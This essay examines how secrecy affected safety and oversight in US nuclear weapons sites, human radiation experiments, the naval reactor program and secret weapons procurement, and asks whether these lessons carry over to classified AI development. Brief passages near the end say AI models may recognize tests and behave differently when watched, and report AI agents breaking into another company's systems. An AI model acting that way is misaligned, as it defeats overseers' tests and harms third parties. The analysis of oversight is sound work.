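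At the Savannah River site in South Carolina, DuPont ran reactors that made plutonium and tritium. In the autumn of 1988, congressional committees released an internal DuPont memo from 1985 that listed 30 reactor incidents, some three decades old. Energy Department officials in Washington said they had not known of many of the incidents. DuPont said it had reported them to the government's local office. Both accounts could be true if the local office, which worked most closely with DuPont, had not passed the information on.

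### The plutonium injections and the 1947 memo

Doctors working for the Manhattan Project injected plutonium into hospital patients to learn how the body distributes and excretes it. They did not expect the patients to benefit. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, one of the project's senior medical officers, recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients because he thought it disclosed nothing the rules protected.

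The AEC overruled him within weeks of taking over. According to the Advisory Committee, a declassification officer wrote in February 1947 that the experimenters and the government were open to "a devastating lawsuit" without proper consent documents. The AEC had none it could rely on.

On April 17, 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC sent a general instruction to its office in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. *U.S. AEC document* (Valtin, 2012) reposted the full text. Haywood wanted the AEC to withhold any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits" and to classify papers on such work Secret. He did not mention national security. He exempted treatments that helped patients and noted that the general manager had prohibited further experiments that did not. The government declassified the memo in February 1994.

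Others at the AEC took a similar approach to Haywood's. The public relations and insurance staff reviewed medical research reports before declassification until at least April 1949. In one review, the insurance staff noted that a paper might "arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees. In September 1947, the acting medical adviser proposed classifying all documents that gave information about known medical or public health hazards.

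The AEC's ethics rules became a reason for secrecy. In letters written in 1947, its general manager, Carroll Wilson, said that experiments on patients needed a reasonable hope of benefit and, by November, informed consent in writing. None of the 17 plutonium injections given before those letters met either requirement. The AEC would declassify only experiments that met the rules, so it kept the injections secret. It also barely circulated the rules, even among its own researchers. Plutonium safety procedures relied on data from the patients, but the main report on the injections was not available to the public until 1971.

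These findings have limits. The Advisory Committee acknowledged that some officials may have thought public hostility itself endangered national security. It also found that after about 1950 the government very rarely classified the existence of human radiation research. In 1955 an AEC adviser said that less than 5 percent of the medical program was classified. But officials also told researchers that a subject was unclassified but should still be kept from the press. Similarly, the White House has shared its unclassified AI testing framework only with the companies involved.

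A 1951 executive order limited classification to matters of national security, but officials reportedly still cited public relations in the early 1970s as a reason to hide details of the injections. A later rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Classification prohibitions*, barred officials from using nuclear secrecy to withhold information that bears solely on public or worker health and safety. The word "solely" leaves room for dispute, and the rule would not have covered figures on contaminated fish that also revealed plutonium output.

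### A safety panel inside the secret

Between 1949 and 1952 the Army's Chemical Corps scattered roughly 13,000 curies of radioactive tantalum over the Utah desert in 65 tests of radiological weapons, which were meant to contaminate ground. The Corps appointed a group of outside experts to advise on public safety. Its chair, Joseph Hamilton, strongly supported the program and had injected a patient with plutonium.

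Hamilton's panel did some of what an overseer should do. Hamilton objected to tantalum, which has a half-life of 117 days, and suggested gold, which has a half-life of 2.7 days. The Corps used tantalum anyway, mainly because existing facilities could produce it. Panel members worried about radioactive dust and asked for aerial monitoring, and they approved further tests partly because surveys showed the contamination had not spread far. The Advisory Committee thought a supporter should not have chaired the panel but judged that the panel had handled the health questions responsibly.

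The panel had no power to tell the public. One member pointed out that prospectors with Geiger counters were searching Utah for uranium and might walk onto the test site. Hamilton first thought of keeping them out. He later proposed a public announcement, but officials refused. A briefing for President Truman had called the risk negligible and warned that the public might react badly because it did not understand radiation. The tests remained formally secret until 1974, and few people knew of them before 1993.

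### What the health studies found

The evidence of physical harm is weaker than the history might suggest. The Hanford Thyroid Disease Study tested whether people with higher doses of Hanford's iodine had more thyroid disease. According to the *HTDS Guide* from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, researchers began with 5,199 birth records and enrolled 3,440 people who had been young children when the releases were highest, many of them from the areas with the highest doses. Doctors examined each person's thyroid, and the researchers estimated doses from where people had lived and what they had eaten and drunk.

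The researchers found no effect of dose. Thyroid cancer, benign nodules, underactive thyroids and the other conditions they checked were about as common in people with high doses as in people with low ones. Of the original 5,199 people, 527 had died, and none of the 504 death certificates they found listed thyroid disease as a cause. Blood calcium was slightly lower in people with higher doses, but still normal, and they could not explain the difference.

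The CDC concludes that any increase in risk from the iodine was probably too small for the best available methods to detect, not that the iodine was harmless. The dose estimates are the main weakness because they depend on how much milk a small child drank in the 1940s and where it came from, which nobody remembers accurately. Random errors like these tend to hide a real effect. The researchers allowed for the uncertainty in their statistics and also compared people directly by residence and milk consumption, with the same result. The most comparable study, of children exposed to fallout from the Nevada bomb tests, found more thyroid tumors when it counted cancers and some benign nodules together, but no clear increase in cancer alone. Those children received their doses over shorter periods.

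Secrecy made this research harder. If Hanford had told families in 1946 what it was measuring on their farms, scientists could have recorded diets and tested milk at the time, instead of having to reconstruct both some 40 years later. The Advisory Committee also doubted that people who had lived with the secret would believe any federally funded study, however good. A farmer near Hanford told the committee about a "death mile" where, he said, every family had thyroid problems, cancer or disabled children. Even if the iodine did not cause those illnesses, the government could no longer reassure him.

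The results at Rocky Flats are similarly inconclusive. Colorado Public Radio's *Rocky Flats And Cancer* (2017) reported that state researchers looked at ten kinds of cancer in ten nearby communities over 24 years. They found raised rates of some, including lung cancer, but people there also smoked more. A comparison of whole communities can't separate residents who breathed the plant's plutonium from those who moved in later. RAC's *Rocky Flats Historical Public Exposures Project* traced the plutonium that neighbors inhaled mainly to routine operations, the 1957 fire and dust from the leaking drums.

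Current radiation exposure outside the site is very low. Hawley and Boyer cite a government estimate that a child living on the most contaminated soil would receive at most 0.14 millirem a year, compared with 10 from a chest X-ray. Many residents distrusted the government's figures, so the state set up a citizens' committee in 1992. The committee chose the 60 sampling sites, the methods and the laboratory, and its results agreed with the government's.

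### How much of the harm came from secrecy

*Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (American Institute of Physics, 1995) quotes the Advisory Committee's judgment that the radiation had probably done less damage than the secrecy and the later failures to deal honestly with the public. It is reasonable to count lost trust as damage, but nobody can measure distrust and tumors on the same scale. The committee also relied on incomplete information. It reported that the Energy Department could find only fragments of the records of the AEC's insurance and declassification branches, and that the military had apparently lost or destroyed several important collections.

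Hanford's largest releases are hard to blame on secrecy. Emissions fell a thousandfold between the war and 1949, though the site stayed secret throughout. The urgency of production, the understanding of the hazard and the AEC's willingness to spend effort on it did change. Secrecy did keep people from protecting themselves, for example by giving their children milk from elsewhere. But until scientists understood the danger of milk, officials wouldn't have known to give that advice, so openness might not have helped.

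The standards of the time are a weaker excuse than they seem. No published body of law then limited what the government could release into the environment, but the Advisory Committee found that the people who ran the releases understood their duty to limit risk, and the Green Run departed from Hanford's own safety practices. The AEC wrote its consent rules in 1947 and secretly used them to decide which experiments to hide. In both cases, outsiders had no way to hold officials to their own standards.

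The safety failures at Rocky Flats came mostly from production pressure and self-regulation. Staff disabled an alarm because it interfered with work, the contractor's officials investigated a fire at the plant they ran, and the government left a known hazard partly unrepaired. Secrecy made this easier by limiting what critics could learn. But the plant ran for about two decades after independent scientists found plutonium in the soil, so openness without enforcement would not have been enough.

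Secrecy did the most direct harm in the human experiments. It kept patients and their families from learning what doctors had done, so they could not sue or seek medical advice. Officials wrote that avoiding lawsuits was one of their aims. Elsewhere, secrecy mainly removed outside pressure that might have corrected failures sooner. Nobody can say how much sooner, because the United States never ran an open weapons program for comparison.

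### The repairs

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, the year of the Savannah River disclosures. The president appoints up to five members with the Senate's consent. The board's staff inspect the department's nuclear weapons facilities, review designs and safety standards, and may see classified information. The board can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and send formal recommendations to the secretary of energy, who must accept or reject them publicly. If a recommendation concerns an imminent or severe threat, the board also sends it to the president.

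The board cannot license a plant, fine a contractor or order a shutdown. Its influence depends on publicity, and it can't publish classified findings. It also has no authority over the Navy's reactors. In 2018 the department issued an order that restricted the board's access to some facilities and information, and Congress wrote stronger access rights into law in the next year's defense bill. The risk in copying this model is that an operator can weaken its overseer by restricting what it may see, and the overseer then needs a legislature willing to step in.

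Compensation came later and works by presumption. The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 gives fixed payments to some uranium workers, participants in bomb tests and people who lived downwind of the tests if they develop certain diseases, without requiring them to prove that radiation made them ill. A 2000 law gives weapons workers with covered illnesses $150,000 and medical care. Where records are too poor to estimate doses, the government can presume that radiation caused certain cancers in a whole group of workers, so that they are not denied compensation because records are missing.

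The 1990 act lapsed in June 2024. Congress revived it in July 2025, raised the payments, and extended it to more downwind areas and to some communities near Manhattan Project waste, including in Missouri. Neither the original act nor the 2025 version covers people whose only exposure came from living downwind of Hanford, where a dose effect has still not been proven. Nearly 15,000 property owners near Rocky Flats joined a class action in 1990 and waited more than 25 years for a $375 million settlement, according to CIVHC's *Incidence of Cancer Diagnoses in the Rocky Flats Region*.

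The Energy Department also stopped destroying records useful for health research in 1989, and in 1993 its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, began an Openness Initiative to release more of them. Contractors finished cleaning up Rocky Flats in 2005, after removing 21 tons of weapons-grade nuclear material and more than 1.3 million cubic meters of waste. The cleanup at Hanford will last for decades, and the department expects the remaining work nationwide to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, most of it at Hanford.

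## The naval nuclear propulsion program and its safety record

The US Navy's reactor program began under the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran Hanford and Rocky Flats. Like those sites, the program worked largely in secret and set its own safety rules, yet it reports that none of its reactors has ever had an accident. The program is a strong example for the argument that a government can develop a dangerous technology secretly and safely.

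The program owes part of its reputation to what it publishes. Most of its technical requirements are classified, according to a NASA study (2003), and so are its reactor safety analyses. But the program issues unclassified reports every year on radiation doses and on discharges into harbors. Its director also testifies in public, as Houston (2025) did before a Senate subcommittee in *Fiscal Year 2026 President’s Budget Request*. Journalists repeat the results. WTOP's *America 250* (2026), a history feature from a Washington news station, credits the founder's engineering discipline with a record free of fatal reactor accidents at sea. The program's mix of secrecy and disclosure comes close to the distinction that the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments drew between hiding a technique and hiding a risk to people.

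### One director for two departments

Hyman Rickover, then a Navy captain and later an admiral, founded the program in 1948 and ran it for more than 33 years. In 1982, the year Rickover retired, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344, which set the program's structure.

Under the order, one director, who may be a civilian or a naval officer, runs the program for both the Navy and the Department of Energy. The secretaries of both departments need the president's approval to appoint the director (Reagan Library, 1982). The term is eight years, which NASA calls the longest chartered tenure in the military, and the secretaries can shorten it only if both agree. Inside the Energy Department, the director reports through the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which also runs the weapons complex, but the U.S. Code section *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors* guarantees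 the director direct access to the energy secretary. NASA describes similar access to the secretary of the Navy.

The director's authority covers research, design, construction, testing, operation, maintenance and disposal, as well as training and the selection of people who run the reactors. The director also sets and enforces the program's safety standards.

In October 1984, Congress provided that the order would stay in force "until changed by law" (U.S. Code, 2012), and it enacted the same sentence again in December 2025 (U.S. Code, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, 2025). A president therefore cannot cancel the order by signing a new one, although he can cancel most of the classification rules that way.

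Formally, this structure repeats the conflict of interest at the weapons plants. The Department of Energy's *Meeting Summary* (2003), from a hearing on safety oversight, describes the department as owner, customer and regulator. Naval Reactors, a name used for the headquarters and often for the whole program, gives one person much the same combination of roles. If its record is better than that of the weapons plants, the reason must be mostly how the program operates in practice.

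### How the program works

According to NASA's study, about 380 people worked at the program's headquarters in 2003, 300 of them engineers. Everyone in management had technical training, including the head of public communications. At least two senior engineers interviewed each officer who applied to operate reactors. The director then interviewed the applicant and decided whether to accept them.

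Officers and enlisted operators spend 24 weeks in a classroom course and another 24 training on a working reactor. They then qualify again on their own ship. Operators must renew their qualification every two years with a written examination, and some also face an oral board. Once a year, a separate examining board of four to seven people spends two or three days aboard. It tests the engineering department, reads its records and watches it handle simulated emergencies. The board reports to both the ship's chain of command and Naval Reactors, so a captain cannot keep a bad result from headquarters.

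Technical staff have other ways to bypass local commanders. Naval Reactors keeps its own representatives in field offices at shipyards and laboratories. They make unannounced visits on all three daily shifts and may stop an unsafe operation on the spot. The heads of these offices and of the main contractors each speak privately with the director at least every two weeks. The captain of each nuclear ship writes to the director every quarter, or monthly during major maintenance.

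Headquarters makes technical decisions by letter. An engineer drafts the letter and circulates it to every interested section, and a pink copy goes to the director at the same time. Each reviewer must be satisfied with both the part in their own specialty and the action as a whole. If they cannot agree, those who object write a dissent, and the director reads both sides before deciding. The reactor safety section has no veto, and NASA describes it as one of many equals. The program set it up this way because it wants every engineer to answer for safety and fears that a separate safety office would let the others relax.

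The program gives small faults the same attention as large ones. Ships and training reactors must report any deviation from normal operation, and the director receives a copy of each report. Headquarters auditors mark a site down if its self-assessment missed a problem they found, which gives managers a reason to find problems first. Future captains hear one lecture about megacuries of radioactivity and another about picocuries, which are a billion billion times smaller. The instructors want them to worry about tiny amounts of radioactivity so that they never have to deal with large ones.

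The engineering is conservative. Reactors largely regulate themselves, have large safety margins, and give operators time to respond when something fails. Designers avoid changing an existing design unless there is a clear benefit. They also limit alarms to those that need an operator's response. At Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania power plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979, more than 50 alarms were active before the accident, and about 100 more followed.

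Naval Reactors gives its classified safety analyses to the civilian Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the commission's advisory committee of reactor experts, which assess the design of each new class in detail. The commission does not license the Navy's reactors, however, and NASA describes outside safety review as "limited to" these two bodies. They examine designs, while the program itself judges how well crews run the reactors.

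Payment terms may also contribute to the safety record. The main naval contractors receive their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonuses. Their profit therefore does not depend on performance ratings, as it did at Rocky Flats, and they do not lose a production bonus if they stop work to fix a fault.

### The record, and who reports it

| Measure | Latest figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Operation, in reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) | More than 7,600 by December 2024, then more than 7,700 | Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program; Navy news service |
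| Distance steamed on nuclear power | More than 177 million miles by December 2024, then more than 178 million | The same |
| Average dose to shipyard workers, 2025 | 0.009 rem | Program's dose report |
| Average dose to the fleet, 2025 | 0.006 rem | Program's dose report |
| Highest annual dose to any individual, 1980 to 2025 | No more than 2 rem | Program's dose report |
| Long-lived gamma radioactivity released into ports and harbors, 2025 | Less than 0.002 curie | Program's environmental report |

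Every figure in the table is self-reported. The totals to December 2024 come from the overview by the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), which counts 97 reactors in operation and says that there has "never been a reactor accident". The later totals come from a Navy news service article on DVIDS, *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*. The doses come from *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026), which was written by program staff and approved by the program's director. The harbor figure comes from the program's *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (2026).

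The radiation doses are very low. Federal rules allow a worker 5 rem, a unit of radiation dose, in a year. According to Mueller and colleagues, the average nuclear-trained sailor living aboard ship received less than 3 percent of the dose an average American gets from natural sources. The combined dose of everyone the program monitored was about 2 percent of its 1966 peak, although the Navy now has 17 percent more nuclear ships. But the total rose between 2024 and 2025, from 176 to 236 rem in the shipyards, where more ships were in overhaul, and from 89 to 104 rem in the fleet.

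The history of the radiation limit is better evidence for self-regulation than the averages are. In 1967, Naval Reactors, a secret program, imposed a limit of 5 rem a year on itself, which was stricter than the law required. Federal rules then allowed up to 3 rem a quarter, subject to a lifetime total that grew with age. The annual limit of 5 rem became binding on civilian plants only in 1994, 27 years after Naval Reactors adopted it.

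Outsiders can check parts of the safety record. The Environmental Protection Agency and state governments have surveyed harbors and, by the program's account, found no discernible effect. American nuclear ships call at more than 150 ports in over 50 countries and dependencies, and a host government needs no clearance to sample its own water. Researchers at Yale, New York University and Johns Hopkins have studied the health of submariners and shipyard workers, most recently in a 2022 study of more than 370,000 workers. The program says none of the studies linked radiation to cancer. At the small doses involved, a study could easily miss a small effect, and submariners are healthier than average because the Navy screens them.

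The program also issued no edition of its overview from 2021 through 2024, according to the Naval Reactors Historical Association's *2025 NNPP Annual Report (Gray Book)* (2025).

### What the outside praise is worth

NASA and the Navy began comparing their safety practices in August 2002, about six months before the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up, killing its crew of seven. The accident interrupted the work and made its results more urgent. In the July 2003 report, NASA called Naval Reactors "a world-class 'high reliability organization'".

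NASA compared poorly with Naval Reactors. Its shuttle managers set requirements so demanding that they were effectively goals, then signed waivers for the parts that fell short. Naval Reactors set the minimum requirements it thought necessary and achievable, and allowed almost no exceptions. It also ran a seminar that taught the 1986 loss of the shuttle *Challenger* as a warning about ignoring dissent. Fifteen senior NASA managers attended the 143rd session in May 2003. NASA had no comparable mandatory training in safety-critical decisions for its project staff.

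The study is weaker evidence than its tone implies. It drew on a few meetings with Naval Reactors staff, most of them in 2003, and a Naval Reactors official helped develop and verify the factual sections. NASA was looking for practices to adopt and did not audit how closely crews followed them.

Some other praise relies on the same material. In September 2003 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2003) wrote to the director, Admiral Frank Bowman, to commend the program's commitment to protecting the public. The letter cited the program's own annual reports and the NASA study. *National Nuclear Security Administration*, an assessment by the White House budget office, gave the program the office's top rating, "Effective", but it also covered management and the delivery of new reactors.

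In the early 1990s, Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office, spent 14 months examining the program's laboratories and land-based training reactors, with unrestricted access to staff, facilities and records. NASA reports that the auditors read more than 1,700 of some 12,000 incident reports and found mostly trivial events, such as blown fuses and loose wires. They told a House panel that they had found "no significant deficiencies". The review did not cover ships at sea, but it shows that people outside the executive branch can examine a secret reactor program in depth.

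NASA recommended stronger independent engineering and safety organizations for itself, and suggested another Navy program, SUBSAFE, as a possible model for independent checks. It did not propose copying Naval Reactors by making safety part of every job, which complicates the usual lesson drawn from that program. Bowman (2003), in *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman, U.S. Navy*, described his program to a House committee after the *Columbia* accident and also avoided prescribing its structure for NASA.

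### Lost submarines, a leak and forged records

The Navy created SUBSAFE because the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive off New England on April 10, 1963, with 129 people aboard. The Navy's court of inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably burst and flooded the engine room, and that the water had probably caused an electrical failure that shut down the reactor. The crew then had no propulsion, and ice probably blocked the air lines they needed to empty the ballast tanks. Some analysts of the underwater sound recordings think the electrical failure came first. The Navy kept much of the inquiry's record from the public until 2020, when it began releasing documents after a retired submarine captain sued.

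The program can still say that it has had no reactor accident, since *Thresher*'s reactor did not overheat or explode. But shutting down a reactor to protect it can sink a submarine that needs power to climb. After *Thresher* sank, Naval Reactors changed its procedures so that crews could restore propulsion faster. An organization that measures its success by one kind of accident can contribute to another kind, and a secret AI project could do the same if it counted only the failures its tests were designed to find.

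The Navy responded by dividing authority over the safety of the rest of the submarine, the opposite of its approach to the reactor. The SUBSAFE program covers the hull and the systems that keep water out or bring the boat back up. Sullivan (2003), the admiral in charge of ship design, told Congress that his office held authority over SUBSAFE's technical requirements. A submarine program manager who wants to depart from them needs the agreement of that office, which is not responsible for the manager's budget or schedule.

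USS *Scorpion* sank southwest of the Azores in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy never established why. *Scorpion* had not received full SUBSAFE certification, and no public evidence suggests that its reactor caused the sinking. The Navy says that monitoring at the wrecks of *Scorpion* and USS *Thresher* shows the reactor fuel is still intact.

Later failures were much smaller, but they bear more directly on the program's working practices. In 2008 the Navy disclosed that a valve on the submarine USS *Houston* had leaked slightly radioactive water for about two years, while the submarine visited ports in Japan, Guam and Hawaii. The Navy estimated the total radioactivity released at less than half a microcurie (a millionth of a curie), which was harmless. The delay in finding the leak was more troubling, because the program tells future captains to worry about picocuries.

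Sailors have also cheated on the program's checks. In 2007 the Navy found that crew members on USS *Hampton* had skipped tests of the reactor's water chemistry and forged the records. In 2014 it announced that sailors at the training reactors in Charleston, South Carolina, had been sharing answers to a qualification examination for at least seven years. It expelled at least 34 people. The annual examinations and audits that NASA admired had not caught the cheating. The Navy learned of it from a sailor, then investigated and told the public.

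### The Soviet comparison

The Soviet Union built its nuclear submarines in deeper secrecy, with far worse results. In July 1961 a reactor on the submarine K-19 lost its coolant in the North Atlantic. The boat had no backup cooling system, so sailors went into the reactor compartment to improvise one, and eight of them died of radiation sickness within weeks. A reactor failure on K-27 killed nine men in 1968. In August 1985, at Chazhma Bay near Vladivostok, workers refueling a submarine raised the reactor's lid with the control rods attached. This started a runaway chain reaction that blew the reactor open and killed ten people.

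Hurried construction, weak quality control and designs with fewer backups explain much of the difference between the Soviet and American safety records. Both fleets were secret, so secrecy alone does not determine how safe a program is. Secrecy may still have contributed to the difference, because the Soviet program was more closed. Naval Reactors had to persuade elected committees to fund it, submitted designs to civilian experts and sent ships to foreign ports that could refuse them. The Soviet navy faced almost no such outside checks, and its government hid accidents from the public for years.

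The comparison also suggests that exposure to a risk improves safety only if the people exposed can influence the design. A popular explanation of the American record is that crews have a strong interest in safety because, as the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program points out, they live close to the reactor and depend on it for air and water. Soviet crews shared that danger in a more extreme form, and it did not keep them safe. American crews also had a say in how their ships were built. NASA found that the Navy assigned them to a new ship years before its reactor started and gave them an active voice in design.

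In January 1961, SL-1, a small Army reactor in Idaho, exploded and killed its three operators. The Army and the Navy both worked with the Atomic Energy Commission, so sharing a parent agency did not ensure that the Army followed the Navy's safety practices. Naval Reactors now uses the accident in its training.

### Whether the model transfers to AI

The best argument for applying the Naval Reactors model to AI is that the program also began with a new technology. In 1948 nobody had built a reactor for a ship. Rickover tried two designs, one cooled by pressurized water and one by liquid metal, and abandoned the second after using it on a single submarine. His first submarine went to sea in less than seven years. Strict standards did not stop the program from developing an immature technology quickly, so the pace of change in AI is not a sufficient objection to adopting the model.

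The naval program's engineers worked with physics that was already understood. They could calculate how a reactor would respond to a stuck valve, then build a full-size prototype on land to test the calculation. Once they had a design that worked, they stayed with it. By 2003 the program had built 27 plant designs, all but one of them, an early design, on the same basic principle, and had more than 5,400 reactor-years of experience to learn from. AI developers, by contrast, replace their most capable models within months, and lessons about one model may not hold for the next.

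NASA also found that naval reactors gave operators more time to react than the shuttle did. The reactors were deliberately built so that failures would rarely lead quickly to major damage, whereas a failure on the shuttle could become a catastrophe almost at once. Software that can act on outside networks is closer to the shuttle in this respect. A model may also recognize a test and respond to it differently, while a reactor behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching.

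The main difficulty in applying the Navy's approach to AI is deciding what to require. NASA summed up the Navy's philosophy as "requirements and compliance": officials decide what is necessary for safety, then check relentlessly that everyone has done it. This works if they know what safety requires, but no agreed set of measurements yet shows that a frontier model is safe. A project that rigorously enforced the wrong requirements would thoroughly document an unsafe system's compliance with them, and its staff might trust the system more than they should.

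Shared risk would also be a weaker incentive for care in AI development than on a submarine, where the crew suffers first if the reactor fails. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the damage fell on a different company. Developers would suffer in a worldwide catastrophe, but so would everyone else, so that risk gives them no more reason for care than the rest of the public has.

Several of Naval Reactors' practices do not depend on a settled science, so a classified AI project could adopt them. It could require written dissent, send reports of small faults directly to its director, pay contractors a fixed fee, and station technical staff in each laboratory with the power to stop a test. It could also give its director a long term that no single official can end. However, these measures would slow work down. Naval Reactors permits no action by email and expects each interested specialist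 to agree to a letter before it goes out. A government that had classified AI development to beat a rival would be tempted to drop such rules first.

The naval program benefits from an open civilian nuclear industry, which may be the hardest condition for classified AI development to reproduce. Naval Reactors keeps its own designs secret but constantly studies civilian reactors. Its contractors read the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's notices about faulty pumps and circuit breakers, look for the same parts on ships, and fix or replace them. The commission's experts can judge a secret design because they have spent their careers on public ones. A single classified AI project could learn from outsiders in the same way if the rest of the field stayed open. But if the government classified all frontier work, cleared reviewers would soon have no comparable public systems on which to build their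 expertise.

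## Failed and fraudulent programs behind special access

Congress's auditors could read 1,700 incident reports from the naval reactor program because the program gave them unrestricted access. Special access programs restrict access to people on a list, and a manager can easily leave an independent cost analyst off it because the work can continue without one.

Budget staff, engineers and auditors elsewhere in the government normally compare a large weapons program's reports with its plans. When access to the program is restricted, most of them cannot read the reports, and those who can may work for the manager they are supposed to judge. Engineers from an earlier or rival program, who may already have solved the same problem, usually have no access either. As a result, the only people who know about a failure may be those who would be blamed for it.

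### The A-12

The Navy's A-12 was meant to be a stealthy, carrier-based attack plane. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) states that it was a special access program from the beginning. In January 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop it, at a target price of $4.379 billion and a ceiling of $4.777 billion. The government and the companies would share cost growth between those two figures, and the companies would bear anything above the ceiling. The companies promised eight aircraft for flight tests and a first flight in June 1990.

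Neither company had enough experience with the advanced composite materials the plane needed. The companies also allowed nine months to get from design to assembly, when fourteen was normal. People inside the government noticed the trouble early.

| Date | Source of the warning | What it said | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
| March and July 1989 | A Navy cost analyst | Up to $200 million over the ceiling | The program manager gave his superiors a lower figure |
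| August to October 1989 | The Pentagon comptroller's staff | $500 million over the ceiling and two years late | Shelved it |
| March 1990 | Gary Christle, a Pentagon cost analyst | $1 billion over budget and a year late | Mentioned it to the defense secretary at two briefings, without urgency |
| May 4, 1990 | The contractors, informally | They would very probably exceed the ceiling | Kept it from the Navy's acquisition chief |
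| June 1, 1990 | The contractors, formally | An overrun they could not absorb, a late first flight and missed specifications | Ordered inquiries |

Christle's experience is the best evidence that the access rules did harm. The Air & Space Forces Association's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) reports that he joined a Pentagon review of the plane on March 26, 1990, got access to the classified data, and had his estimate a day later. The review had already run for more than three months without finding the overrun. His boss, John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, discounted the estimate because he thought Christle was a "new kid on the block" who did not know the program. Betti would have had little basis for that objection if Christle had followed the A-12 since 1988.

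Secrecy also changed how people reported on the A-12. Officials who worked for Defense Secretary Dick Cheney and for the Navy secretary did not have access to the program, and managers passed on information by word of mouth instead of following the standard reporting procedures. On April 26, 1990, Cheney assured members of Congress that the A-12 was doing well. On May 31 the Navy ordered the first six production aircraft for $1.198 billion, and the contractors' formal warning arrived the next day. The Los Angeles Times (1990) quotes a finding that senior officials placed the order while aware of "significant cost schedule and technical risk" that top managers had not seen.

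Some of the concealment was of a kind that also occurs in open programs. After the contractors' informal warning in May, the program manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, wanted to brief the Navy's acquisition chief candidly. Rear Admiral John Calvert, who was between them in the chain of command, reportedly said he would not take up a problem without a solution. Elberfeld's briefing shrank to a two-page paper and then to one page, and Calvert told him not to bring even that. Elberfeld attended the meeting but did not raise the matter. In an open program, somebody outside the chain of command has a better chance of seeing the same figures.

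Cheney cancelled the A-12 in January 1991, before any had flown. By then it was at least $1 billion over budget, 18 months late and 8,000 pounds too heavy, and nobody could tell him what finishing it would cost.

Chester Paul Beach, the Navy lawyer who led the service's internal inquiry, had reported in November 1990 that the existing controls were good enough to reveal the problems but that officials had not operated them properly. He faulted the contractors for not reporting the overrun they expected, Elberfeld for misjudging the risks, the head of the Naval Air Systems Command for weak oversight, and Calvert's office for failing to inform its superiors. He recommended disciplining those officers and some of the government's contract staff and auditors at the two plants. He also wanted a pool of experts from across the Pentagon to carry out special reviews. The Department of Defense Inspector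 General judged his account accurate and agreed with all the recommendations.

Beach put most of the blame on people, as did the Navy secretary, who told Cheney that the procurement system was not at fault. The secretary had an obvious interest in that explanation. The inspector general's review gives it less independent support than it might appear to, because the auditors cited Beach on the internal controls instead of examining them.

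Even so, secrecy was only partly to blame for the failure. The Navy's analyst and the comptroller's staff found evidence of an overrun in 1989, and officials with access ignored them. The fixed-price contract also discouraged candor, because the companies depended on progress payments that the government would have cut if anyone had forecast an overrun. Beach found that the Navy had signed off on items before the work was complete. Clearing more analysts would have put the $1 billion estimate on paper sooner, but officials would still have had to act on it.

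The companies were also on opposing teams in a competition to build an Air Force fighter, and one Pentagon analyst thought each had withheld technology from the other that could have helped the A-12. They later argued in court that the government had withheld stealth know-how gained in other secret programs. The state secrets privilege complicated the case, and the parties did not settle until 2014.

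### Secret agencies as buyers

Intelligence agencies usually protect their large purchases with their own compartments instead of Pentagon special access rules, but the effect on reviewers is similar. In 1999, the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and runs American spy satellites, hired Boeing to develop a new generation of them called Future Imagery Architecture. Lockheed Martin, which had built the previous optical satellites, lost the competition.

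In 2003 a task force of two Pentagon advisory boards found the Future Imagery Architecture satellite program underfunded and technically flawed, and judged that Boeing could not carry it out as planned. The government cancelled the optical satellites in 2005. The New York Times later reported a loss of at least $4 billion. Work on the radar satellites continued, and the first reached orbit in 2010.

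The same task force examined a far more open program, the Air Force's SBIRS missile-warning satellites, and found many of the same faults. Officials had accepted unrealistic cost estimates and let requirements grow, and the government had lost many of the experienced engineers it needed to supervise contractors. Secrecy therefore cannot be the main explanation for Boeing's failure. Secrecy had more effect on what the public learned, since officials openly reported the growth in SBIRS costs to Congress, while most of the figures for Future Imagery Architecture came from leaks.

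At about the same time, the NSA was developing Trailblazer, a system for finding useful intelligence in the growing volume of digital communications. The agency gave a leading contract to SAIC in 2002 and abandoned the program in 2006, after spending more than $1 billion, according to press accounts. Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA when the program began, told senators in 2005 that it had gone hundreds of millions of dollars over budget.

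The Pentagon's inspector general had already criticized Trailblazer in a 2004 audit, which found that the NSA was using its resources inefficiently on a system that would not fully exploit the available intelligence. The audit followed a complaint by insiders, some of whom the FBI later investigated. A heavily censored version was released to the public in 2011. Some NSA staff had favored ThinThread, a much cheaper in-house system, and they still say it would have worked better. Outside engineers cannot settle the dispute because they cannot test either system or read the full audit.

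The NRO had earlier lost control of its finances, though no program failed. In 1995 Congress learned that the office had built up a reserve of unspent funds, partly because some satellites had cost less than planned or fallen behind schedule. Early press reports put the sum above $1 billion, and by 1996 estimates had risen to nearly $4 billion. The office's overseers in the Pentagon, the CIA and Congress had not known how much it held. The government removed the NRO's director and deputy director in February 1996.

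There was no sign that anyone had stolen the NRO's reserve. But a legislature loses much of its control over an agency when it doesn't know about a reserve that large, because the agency can pay for new work or cover an overrun without asking. The government did not admit that the NRO existed until 1992, so few outsiders had any experience reading its accounts.

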